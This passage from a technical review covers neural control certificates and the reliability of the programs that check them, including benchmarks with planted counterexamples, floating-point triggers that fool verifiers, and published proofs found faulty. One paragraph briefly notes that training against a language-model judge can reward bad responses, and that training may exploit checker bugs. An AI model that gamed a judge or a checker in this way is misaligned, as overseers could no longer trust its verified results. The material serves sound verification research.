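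In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found a more basic mistake in the published code for the path-following vehicle. A vehicle on a circular path has to keep steering even when it is exactly on course. The code used a policy whose output at the target is always zero, so a vehicle placed at the target would immediately drift away. Li and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "vacuous". The falsifier could not detect the mistake at the target because its formula excludes a ball around it. If the inequalities hold outside the ball, the vehicle still stays near the path, but the claim that it converges to the path is false. Li and colleagues found the same fault in policies released with a later method. One of these policies applied an input of 0.37 at a target where the correct input was zero.

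### Exact checks for neural policies

Almost all of Chang and colleagues' policies were linear, and only V was a neural network. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) made the policy a neural network too, and subtracted its output at the target so that the input there is correct by construction. They also replaced the model f with a third network fitted to simulated data.

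All three networks use leaky ReLU units. Each unit's output is a straight line with one slope below zero and another above it, so the change in V over one step consists of flat pieces. A mixed-integer program can find the exact maximum of such a function over a region. It represents each unit by linear constraints and a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit's input is above or below zero. If the largest violation is zero, the certificate is valid, and no ball around the target has to be excluded. Otherwise the solver returns the worst counterexample and others found during the search.

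Dai and colleagues compared two ways of using these results for joint training. One adds the counterexamples to a growing training set. The other treats the largest violation as the loss and computes how it changes with the weights of the policy and V, holding the yes-or-no variables fixed.

| System | State variables | Adding counterexamples | Minimising the largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
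| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 16 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | No result after 5 days | 66 hours |

The times are averages over ten runs, or three for the largest system, and the average for adding counterexamples on the planar quadrotor omits two runs that timed out. Dai and colleagues do not regard the comparison as conclusive, but they suspect that the networks overfit to the list of counterexamples, removing the violations at those states while creating large ones elsewhere. A few states represent a two-dimensional region fairly well, but a twelve-dimensional region needs far more.

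The neural policies also performed better than LQR. In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor, the neural policy reached the hover point from 9,996 starting states and LQR from 8,078, and LQR never succeeded where the neural policy failed. Many of LQR's failures occurred because it ignores thrust limits and commanded more thrust than the rotors could produce. Some of these flights started outside the region that the solver had checked, so the result is evidence about the policy, not the certificate.

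### One complete check at the end

Running an exact solver in every round of training is slow, so Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use one only after training. During training they find counterexamples by projected gradient descent, which starts from many random states and moves each one in the direction that increases the violation while keeping it inside the region. This search takes little compute but can miss violations. A miss may waste a training run, but it cannot produce a false proof, because the finished networks must still pass a complete checker, α,β-CROWN.

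Yang and colleagues also changed the statement to be proved. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box, even though the certified set, the largest level set of V inside it, covered only part of the box. Yang and colleagues require that, at every state x in the box, at least one of two things holds:

- V(x) is at least ρ, so x lies outside the certified set.
- V shrinks by a fixed proportion over the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

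The certified set then consists of all states in the box where V is below ρ. In one of their examples, a system on a plane moves 10 per cent closer to its target at every step, V is the squared distance, and the box is a square with sides of length 2. The older method certifies the largest circle that fits in the square, with an area of about 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, with an area of 4.

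For the planar quadrotor, training failed under the older condition, with gradient search finding counterexamples throughout. Under the new condition, training succeeded and α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 1.1 hours. Yang and colleagues also certified a quadrotor that observes its surroundings only through six lidar beams. That proof took 8.9 hours and covers eight dimensions, because it has to account for errors in the estimated state as well as the state itself. They describe it as the first formal certificate of its kind.

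On the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, the new certified sets contained those of three earlier methods, including Neural Lyapunov Control. Part of this advantage comes from a larger search region, since Chang and colleagues considered only pendulum states within a distance of 6, while Yang and colleagues allowed each coordinate to reach 12. A cleaner comparison uses networks that Yang and colleagues trained with the code of a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues. On these same networks, the new condition still certified a larger set.

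While making these comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that one of the proofs by Wu and colleagues, for a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables, had covered the wrong states. The proof was supposed to cover a box with every coordinate between −1 and 1, except for a small box around the target with every coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1. A state is outside the small box if at least one coordinate exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, but the code checked only states where all six did. Those states make up 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of the large box's volume, so the check skipped almost half of the states it should have covered.

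Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training on this aircraft. The original certificate therefore remains unproved, though this does not show that it fails at any particular state. Leaving states unchecked is more serious in joint training because counterexamples come only from the region the checker searches, so nothing pushes the policy or V to satisfy the conditions elsewhere.

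### How α,β-CROWN proves an inequality

The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the checker works. The program encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines, one at or below it and one at or above it. It then combines these lines, working backwards from the output, into one linear lower bound for the whole expression. If the bound is positive throughout a box, so is the expression.

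Suppose a policy halves the distance x to the target at every step, and V(x) = |x|. The program has to show that the decrease in V, |x| − |x/2|, is positive. On the range from −1 to 1, the most useful straight line below |x| is the constant 0, and the lowest line above |x/2| is the constant 0.5. The lower bound on the decrease is therefore −0.5, which is too low to show that the decrease is positive, although its true value is |x|/2. If the program splits the range at zero, |x| and |x/2| are straight lines on each half, so the bound is exact. It is positive everywhere except at the target, where V is already 0.

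This repeated cutting is called branch and bound. In a typical run, the program first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to bound the whole box, and finally splits the parts that remain undecided. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of parts at once. The run ends with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no verdict. Because the bounds are always conservative, the method is sound as long as the code is correct.

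On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables, Li and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds and dReal took almost 11 hours. On their other two-dimensional systems, α,β-CROWN was about 30 to 430 times faster than dReal.

### Putting the checker's bounds into the loss

Certified training corrects the networks using the checker's bounds on whole boxes of states, rather than counterexamples at particular states. If gᵢ is the lower bound that α,β-CROWN computes for a required quantity on box i, the loss is the average of max(0, −gᵢ) over the boxes. The bounds are computed with ordinary matrix operations, so the program can differentiate them with respect to the weights of V and the policy. When training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the program splits the box and continues with the pieces.

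Unlike a sampled loss, this one reaches zero only if no box has a negative bound. It can also be positive when nothing is violated. In the example with V(x) = |x|, the loss on the undivided range would be 0.5 even though the certificate is valid. Training therefore favours networks that are easy to check as well as correct. According to the tutorial, certified training on the planar quadrotor produced a model that α,β-CROWN could verify five times faster than one trained on counterexamples.

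Using a sound checker's output as a training signal avoids one risk of training a language model against a judge, which can give a bad response a high score. A sound lower bound never exceeds the true value, so no change to V or the policy can make it positive on a box that contains a violation. This protection disappears if the checker's code contains an error, since training could then exploit it.

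*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a neural barrier function B with a loss that proves B valid when it reaches zero, so no separate check is needed. The method passes whole sets of states through the network and encloses every value B can take on them. The loss has one term each for the initial states, the unsafe states and the surface where B = 0, which no trajectory may cross towards the unsafe states. This surface shifts with every update, so the method encloses it again each time. The paper trains only the barrier, for a fixed system, so it does not show whether the method would also succeed if the policy changed during training.

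### From two dimensions to twelve

Counterexample training improves a policy and certificate that almost work, but it often fails from a poor start. Žikelić and colleagues also found that the starting policy is important. In their 2025 method, Li and colleagues therefore add an earlier stage based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov.

A Zubov function is based on the system's distance from the target, added up over all future time from a given starting state. This total is finite if the system returns quickly enough and infinite if it never returns. The function compresses the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is 0 at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the system returns. If V learns this function, its value at a state is a running estimate of whether the current policy can bring the system back from there.

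The first stage uses this estimate to choose training states, taking some from inside the estimated region and some from where V is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely land inside the region, since for a cart balancing a pole the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the training box. During training, the program regularly simulates trajectories from inside the region and extends the box to include the farthest points that returning trajectories visit. For one simple system with two state variables, the box grew from ±1 in both coordinates to ±27.6 and ±9.6. The second stage then removes counterexamples in the usual way.

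The strongest evidence that Li and colleagues obtained depended heavily on the number of state variables:

| System | State variables | Strongest evidence for the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Four small benchmarks | 2 | Proof, in about 4 seconds each |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Proof, in about 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Gradient search found no counterexample, plus a proof that the system cannot leave a smaller inner set |
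| Take-off aircraft and ducted fan | 6 | Gradient search found no counterexample |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | Simulated trajectories converged, but gradient search still found counterexamples |

The proofs leave out a small set around the target, which made up less than 0.1 per cent of the certified set on every system with a full proof. Li and colleagues leave out a level set of V, which lets them also prove that the system enters this set in finite time and stays there.

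On the cart, the certified set was on average over 300 times larger than the best earlier one. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report a factor of about 150,000 for a region in which a search found no violation, but α,β-CROWN did not prove that the system returns to its target from everywhere in that region.

On the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, longer searches with more starting points often still found violations, even after prolonged counterexample training. The candidate V was therefore not a valid certificate on the region it was meant to cover. Yet more than a million simulated trajectories from this region all converged. If the starting states were independent random draws, this would put the share of failing starts below about 3 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. The policy may be very good, but the evidence for that comes from the simulations, not from V.

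The same gap is clearer in Li and colleagues' cart experiment. Without the second stage, every run still passed the trajectory test, but gradient search refuted every certificate. With both stages, every run passed the trajectory test, the gradient search and the formal proof.

Much of the difficulty comes from cutting the region into boxes. With ten slices per coordinate, a two-dimensional region has 100 boxes, a six-dimensional one has a million and a twelve-dimensional one has a trillion. α,β-CROWN cuts more finely only where it needs to, so it can handle more dimensions before the number of boxes becomes too large. Continuous-time systems are also harder to check because the rate of change of V is a sum of products between the slope of V and the system's motion, and linear bounds on products are loose. Dai and colleagues ran a complete check in twelve dimensions, but in discrete time,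 on a relatively small region and for an approximate model.

### When the model is wrong

The network approximating the three-dimensional quadrotor's dynamics had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, roughly a hundred times larger than for the smaller systems. A more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. In simulations with the approximate model, V always decreased, as the proof requires. When Dai and colleagues simulated the original equations instead, V sometimes rose. The quadrotor still reached its hover point every time, but the proof no longer guaranteed that it would.

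Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, measure how much error a certificate can tolerate. Each of their systems must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region, and the certificate V must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches the goal. They strengthen this condition by requiring V to fall for every possible next state within a distance δ of the one the model predicts.

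Limiting the steepness of V helps the certificate tolerate errors in the state. If V can change by at most L per unit of distance, an error of size δ can raise it by at most Lδ. If V would have decreased by ε without the error, it still decreases by at least ε − Lδ, which is positive whenever δ is less than ε/L. With ε = 0.005 and L = 2, the certificate tolerates errors smaller than 0.0025. A flatter V tolerates larger errors if ε stays the same. Training can't gain robustness merely by scaling V down, because that shrinks ε and L by the same factor.

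Wang and colleagues trained certificates for a pendulum and a spacecraft docking task with and without adversarial training, which used the worst next states that a gradient search could find near the predicted one. After training, they used a complete checker to find the largest error for which the guarantee held. They then simulated runs in which an adversary chose each error to raise V as much as possible.

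| Training method | Pendulum: proved error bound | Pendulum: success at error 0.01 | Docking: proved error bound | Docking: success at error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 39% | 0.0094 | 34% |
| Adversarial next states | 0.0078 | 89% | 0.0131 | 17% |
| Limit on steepness | 0.0084 | 70% | 0.0172 | 83% |

All the ordinary certificates were valid for the exact model, yet most of these runs failed. The errors in the simulations were well beyond the proved bounds, so the failures do not contradict the proofs, but they show that a valid certificate for one model may give little protection under a slightly different one. Random errors did not reveal this weakness. When Wang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.05 at each step, every method succeeded in 100 per cent of runs on both tasks. The percentages come from only two trained models per method, so small differences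 between methods mean little.

Approximating f does not have to weaken a proof. Where the checker could not handle a function such as a sine, Wang and colleagues enclosed it between upper and lower bounds made of straight segments. A proof that holds for everything between the bounds also holds for the original function. Dai and colleagues fitted a network to simulated data and gave only its average error, which does not limit the error at any particular state.

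For a real machine, engineers would need a value of δ that the model's error never exceeds. If they estimate it from a finite number of measurements, they may miss the largest error, just as checking only sampled states can miss a violation. Wang and colleagues also consider only errors in the state. They leave for future work errors in the policy's observations and in the inputs it applies.

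## Tests of the programs that check certificates

Even when the model f is accurate, a complete check can give a false guarantee if the checker is faulty. Joint training uses the checker to supply counterexamples and to determine when training can stop, so a fault can distort the networks as well as the result of the check. Researchers have found ordinary programming bugs in checkers and a mismatch between the exact arithmetic that the proofs assume and the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

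### Why a false proof is hard to notice

Anyone can test a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to test, because other programs may fail to find a violation even when one exists.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of this yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a working counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but a false proof earns the 10 points unless another tool produces a working counterexample.

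In the 2023 competition, a checker called Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a set that no participant could refute. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on problems with known answers. In each problem, the checker must determine whether a small classifier gives the same label to every input in a box around a given point. For half of the boxes, Zhou and colleagues chose a random point inside the box, near its edge, and trained the classifier to mislabel it, so any checker that claims a proof for one of these boxes is wrong.

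Many checkers start with a quick gradient search for counterexamples, so the planted ones had to escape it. The training loss had two parts:

- The first part penalised the network until the wrong label led by a score of 0.01 at the chosen point. A larger lead would have made the point easier to find.
- The second part was adversarial training, in which a gradient search looks for other mislabelled points in the box and the network learns to label them correctly. Correcting new points tended to bring back old errors, so Zhou and colleagues kept the points from the last 300 rounds in the loss.

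They then attacked the finished networks much harder, with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start, and dropped every problem on which an attack succeeded. Across 26 networks, 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples survived. Three of the four checkers they tested gave false proofs:

| Checker | Networks affected | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on the network's units | Two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
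| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input box | The same two | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on the network's units | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input box | The same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One with tanh units, two vision transformers | 29 of 30 |

The fourth checker, PyRAT, gave no false proofs, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou, but neither program could handle vision transformers.

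α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a software package called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling. A pooling layer replaces each patch of an image with its mean, and the package assumed that the distance between patches always equals their width. When it did not, the package silently computed wrong bounds. Its developers fixed the bug with the help of the test cases, and both checkers adopted the fix. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

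α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because of a bug in code they shared. This weakens a common safeguard, which is to run two checkers and trust the result if they agree.

No checker gave a false proof on SoundnessBench's plain fully connected networks, which most resemble the policies and certificates in control experiments. But SoundnessBench tests only classifiers. A certificate check also has to bound the model f and, in continuous time, products of the slope of V and the system's motion. These tests would not reveal errors in the code that computes those bounds.

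Passing the benchmark is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by making them discard a random share of the smaller boxes they created at each step. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when the share reached 38 to 45 per cent, so a checker that discarded a third of these boxes would have passed.

The benchmark has since become part of the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in the competition's version has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

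### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

A checker with no bugs may still prove something about a function that differs from the one the computer runs. The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but in 64-bit arithmetic it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

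Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed early on that rounding can invalidate guarantees of a kind already published. They trained image classifiers with a standard robustness method and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete checker. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its label. Then they found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error, and added tiny random variations. In 82 of 320 cases, the running network mislabelled an image that MIPVerify had declared safe. Of these 82 failures, 32 came from a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors, although only a fifth of the 320 cases used it.

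CROWN, an incomplete checker, was harder to exploit. It proved 29 of the 32 original handwritten-digit images safe but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds could not prove safety at such narrow margins. Jia and Rinard could make it give a false proof only by constructing a special network.

This suggests that ordinary rounding threatens a certificate mainly where its inequalities barely hold. For a Lyapunov function, this includes states near the target, where the decrease in V shrinks to zero. Elsewhere, the inequalities can hold by a wide margin. The pendulum certificates that Wang and colleagues trained tolerated errors of at least 0.0015 in the next state, far more than a small network's usual rounding error.

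Rounding errors can become large, however. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on how the computer adds. They inserted a unit that computes a sum such as ω + 1 − ω. Here ω is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect, which is 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Depending on the result, the network either classifies digits normally, with 98.11 per cent accuracy, or switches to wrong labels, with 0.11 per cent accuracy.

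Two networks reacted to precision, one switching to wrong labels in 32-bit arithmetic and the other in 64-bit, and three reacted to the order of addition. The three sums were progressively harder for checkers:

- The easy sum repeats a block of four copies of ω/4, a 1 and four copies of −ω/4. Adding from left to right gives 0, and any other result triggers the wrong labels.
- The medium sum adds 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, then −ω. The usual order gives 2, but adding ω early wipes out the small terms, and a result of 0 triggers the wrong labels.
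- The hard sum adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. A checker's bounds include the dangerous result only if it happens to add ω first or second.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight checkers on 100 test images. A checker passed only if it refused to certify any of them.

| Trigger | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Missed | Missed |
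| Easy sum | Caught | Caught |
| Medium sum | Missed | Caught |
| Hard sum | Missed | Missed |

β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN, gave the same results in all three configurations that Szász and colleagues tried. They attribute the successes on the medium sum to luck, since they prove that none of these methods guarantees correct bounds for every order of addition.

The easy sum switched the labels in five of the eight tested combinations of software, hardware and batch size, the medium sum in one, and the hard sum in none. With the easy sum, one program running on the same graphics processor classified normally when given ten images at a time but failed when given one.

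More precise arithmetic in the checker does not help, because the proof would still be about a different computation from the one that runs. But Szász and colleagues show that bounds are valid if the checker follows the deployed network's exact precision, rounding rules and order of addition. This is realistic for a controller that always runs the same operations in the same order on one processor, but not for a system that may run on varying hardware.

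Rounding also complicates refutations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a refutation of the same statement could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and one whose output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ cannot invalidate another tool's proof.

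### Exact conditions for barriers with corners

Some faults arise earlier, when engineers choose which inequality to check. Many neural barrier functions use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Such a barrier consists of flat pieces and has no single slope where two pieces meet, so dB/dt is undefined there. Several earlier methods assigned a slope at these corners. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that this is not rigorous.

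They prove an exact condition instead. The surface B = 0 passes through flat pieces of B, and w is the slope of B on each piece. Under mild assumptions about the surface, the system can never leave the certified set if and only if, for each of these pieces, w · f(x) ≤ 0 at every point x of the surface on that piece, including its edges.

For example, the certified set of B(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 is a diamond. Suppose the system moves straight towards the centre, with f(x) = −x. At the corner (1, 0), the neighbouring slopes w are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both give w · f(x) = −1, so the corner passes the check. If either slope had given a positive value, the system could have escaped the diamond somewhere near the corner.

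The program first finds one piece of the surface by repeatedly halving the line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the whole surface, which must be connected. On each piece, an optimiser looks for a violation. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

Because the condition is exact, a violation proves the barrier is invalid. Earlier methods could only fail to verify such a barrier, so they gave joint training no counterexample to learn from. Ren and colleagues tested 24 barriers for systems with two to six state variables and proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. An exact method from 2023 verified only 5 and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest. A system with an invalid barrier may still be safe, since another barrier might be valid.

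The new method is still slow. It took 8.6 hours on a barrier with just 24 units for a six-dimensional system. When f is not a polynomial, a proof also depends on dReal, whose answer may be inconclusive.

### Rechecking earlier tools under exact conditions

Many published guarantees leave out a small region around the target or allow a numerical tolerance. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, tested whether such guarantees hold without these allowances. They reran five earlier tools, each on the systems it supports, and rechecked every certificate that a tool accepted under its own rules.

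| Earlier tool | Systems tried | Accepted under its own rules | Accepted under exact conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial search with the solver Z3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Neural barriers checked with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Formulas found by reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| SynNLF | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At least one tool | 51 | 19 | 11 |

Eight of the 19 systems lost their guarantee. In four cases dReal's result was inconclusive, so those certificates may still be valid. The other four were SynNLF certificates that failed the stricter check. SynNLF uses a floating-point solver for its sum-of-squares conditions, so its original acceptances were not exact proofs. The results come from new runs under a common time limit, so the counts do not measure how many certificates in the original papers are wrong.

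Cao and colleagues also searched for new certificates. A language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, one for the policy. A program derives the inequalities that would prove the property and passes most of them to SMT solvers, which look for values that violate an inequality or prove that none exist. Inequalities that the solvers cannot settle go to Lean, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The language model writes the Lean proof but cannot change the statement it must prove, and the system rejects proofs that contain gaps or extra assumptions.

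In one example, a two-dimensional system had to avoid an unsafe disk. In the sign convention used here, the barrier was B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The last inequality, which contained a cosine, required B to decrease everywhere on the circle B = 0. The only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The model's first two Lean proofs failed, one because of a missing theorem name and the other because of incorrect syntax. The third proved that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

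The method proved exact guarantees for 66 of 80 systems from the literature, in some cases with a new policy. These proofs do not validate the original certificates. For one of the 80 systems, an earlier paper used dReal to prove stability for starting distances between 0.01 and 1 from the target, while the benchmark requires a proof for every distance up to 1.

Lean reduces the amount of software one has to trust, but only for part of each result. Across the 81 systems the method certified, including some outside the literature set, SMT solvers settled 253 of the 296 inequalities and Lean settled the other 43. A solver bug could therefore still produce a false guarantee. The certificates are also short formulas, not neural networks. The Lean proofs concern real numbers, so rounding remains a separate problem.

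### Could training learn a checker's errors?

Most of the networks that fooled checkers were built to do so. Zhou and colleagues planted their counterexamples, and Szász and colleagues designed their triggers. Jia and Rinard's main experiment used normally trained networks, but they searched for inputs on which rounding would matter. None of these studies tests whether ordinary joint training tends to produce policies and certificates that a checker wrongly accepts.

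One result suggests that flaws of this kind are hard to hide. When Zhou and colleagues kept points from only the latest round or the last ten rounds of adversarial training, the attacks found every counterexample they had planted. But the researchers counted only these, and the networks may have had other flaws.

Even without drift, repeated checking can let invalid candidates through, just as repeated sampling can. If only one candidate in 1,000 is valid, and a checker accepts every valid candidate and one in every 1,000 invalid ones, about half the candidates it accepts will be invalid.

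Certified training carries a more direct risk of producing networks that pass the check because of a bug in the checker's bounds. One could test this by training networks with the affected pooling layers through the old version of auto_LiRPA, then checking them with the corrected version. Engineers can reduce the risk by running the final check with a program that shares no code with the one used in training. NeuralSAT would not be an independent check on networks trained through α,β-CROWN's bounds, since both programs use auto_LiRPA.

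## Control experiments that rely on sampled states or a learned model

A complete checker can prove a certificate only if engineers can write down the model f and the system is small enough to search. Many robots don't meet these conditions, so engineers test the certificate at sampled states, learn f from recorded motion, or do both. Such tests are evidence about one version of the policy, which joint training keeps changing. Their value therefore depends on what happens to the evidence after a policy update, and on whether engineers also used the same data to train the networks.

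### Learning the barrier, the policy and the model together

Many methods for safe reinforcement learning discover which states are dangerous by entering them. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set out to avoid failures altogether, even during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns little reward, and repeats four steps:

1. Collect trajectories with a noisy version of the current policy. At each state, try up to 100 proposed actions and take one whose predicted outcome stays in the certified set. If there is none, use the policy's own action without noise.
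2. Retrain the model of f on all the data so far.
3. Retrain the barrier B to fit the current policy under that model.
4. Retrain the policy to earn more reward while staying within the limits that B sets.

The model consists of five neural networks that start from different random weights, and B must satisfy its conditions for all five predictions of the next state. The networks tend to disagree where they have little data, which makes those states harder to certify, so the certified set can grow as data accumulate. Luo and Ma call the five predictions a coarse approximation of the model's uncertainty. If all five networks make the same mistake, B may be valid for each of them but not for the real system.

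Two of the three barrier conditions hold because of the way the barrier is built. In the sign convention used here, where B ≤ 0 marks the certified set, the formula is

B(x) = ln(1 + e^(g(x) − g(x₀))) + P(x) − 1

Here g is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and P is a handwritten penalty that is near 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, B is about ln 2 − 1, or −0.31. At an unsafe state, B is positive whatever the weights of g, because the logarithm is always positive and P is above 1. Training therefore cannot relabel unsafe states as safe. In the experiments, however, P reaches 1 only when the system is 1 per cent past its limit, so B could still certify a thin strip of unsafe states.

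The remaining condition is that the policy never takes the system out of the certified set. CRABS searches for violations with 10,000 candidate states. Each candidate moves in the direction that makes the violation worse, plus some random noise, and the program rejects some of the moves by a fixed rule. The noise keeps the candidates from gathering at the same peak. Because B changes little from one training step to the next, the search can continue from the previous candidates. The search can still miss a narrow region of violations, as grid tests can.

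The policy update uses the same search to find the worst states for the current policy, then changes the policy at those states while the barrier B stays fixed. This should keep the old barrier valid for the new policy, but no separate test confirms it. In the next round, the robot collects data with the updated policy as its fallback and the old barrier as its guard, so the argument that it is safe depends on the training having worked.

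CRABS also guards against barriers that become valid by certifying almost nothing. Its training loss penalizes the new B wherever it is higher than the previous one, which makes the certified set less likely to shrink.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two pendulum tasks with two state variables and two cart-and-pole tasks with four. In three of the tasks, the reward encourages the policy to approach the safety limit. In one, the policy earns more the further it tilts the pole, but it must keep the pole within 1.5 radians of vertical, just short of horizontal. CRABS caused no violations in four runs of each task. Earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the simple pendulum, and often several hundred elsewhere. But an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm earned the highest rewards on both cart tasks.

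Four runs without a violation are limited evidence. At 95 per cent confidence, they are compatible with a violation in as many as 53 per cent of future runs of that task. Pooling all 16 runs lowers the figure to 17 per cent, if all four tasks carry the same risk. Luo and Ma produced the safe starting policy with up to 100,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, testing every 10,000 steps and keeping the first version that was safe. Failures during this training do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would need to get a safe starting policy another way.

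In another experiment, Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier with a fixed, hand-designed one. Rewards were low and violations were frequent, possibly because the policy often could not find an action that satisfied the barrier. This supports fitting the barrier to the policy, although a better handmade barrier might have performed closer to the learned one.

Luo and Ma say they do not aim to provide end-to-end formal guarantees. Their method depends on a search that may not find the worst state and on uncertainty estimates from neural networks, and neither comes with a worst-case bound. They also found that an accurate model was harder to learn as the number of state variables grew.

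### A zero loss and a coarse grid

Jin and colleagues had an exact model, so their main uncertainty came from sampling. Their training loss averages over 500 random states before setting negative values to zero, so it can be zero even when the training sample contains a large violation. Suppose a condition requires c(x) ≤ 0. If c is −0.01 at 499 states and 4 at the remaining one, the average is about −0.002 and the loss is zero.

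They therefore test the finished barrier on a grid of 500 points in each region. A grid test proves that c ≤ 0 everywhere if c changes by at most L per unit of distance, every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, and c ≤ −Lτ at every grid point.

Jin and colleagues require a margin of 0.0001. Their pendulum region measures 2π by 10, so with 500 points on a square grid, some states are about 0.25 away from the nearest point. The margin would be large enough only if L were at most 0.0004, so c would have to be almost flat. Their drone has six state variables, so 500 points allow fewer than three values per coordinate. The test therefore provides information about the grid points but little about the states between them.

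The order of the steps is sound, however. The test comes after the last policy update, and it uses a grid separate from the random training states. Any further training would require a new test on fresh points.

### Bounding the probability of failure

When random disturbances affect a system, it may be impossible to rule out failure. A barrier can then bound its probability. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a nonnegative barrier B that is at most η at the start and at least ν at every unsafe state. If B rises by at most c per step on average under the policy, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

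(η + cT) / ν

For example, with η = 0.1, ν = 1, c = 0.0005 and T = 200, the probability of failure is at most 20 per cent.

The method represents B as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on recorded states. It estimates the average next value of B from recorded transitions, so it does not need a formula for f. Its allowance for estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples.

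| Simulated system | State variables | Training steps | Violations during training | Stated probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 |
| Hopper | 11 | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 17 | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 27 | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 |

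Unlike CRABS, this method allows failures during training. According to its pseudocode, it corrects the policy's action only once the system is in an unsafe state. The final policies did better. In tests, they incurred no safety cost on any of the seven systems except the pendulum and the mountain car.

The stated probabilities give a weaker guarantee than they appear to, because the policy changes at every step but the program recomputes the barrier B only every 10,000 steps, or every 50,000 for the humanoid. Between those updates, B may describe an earlier policy.

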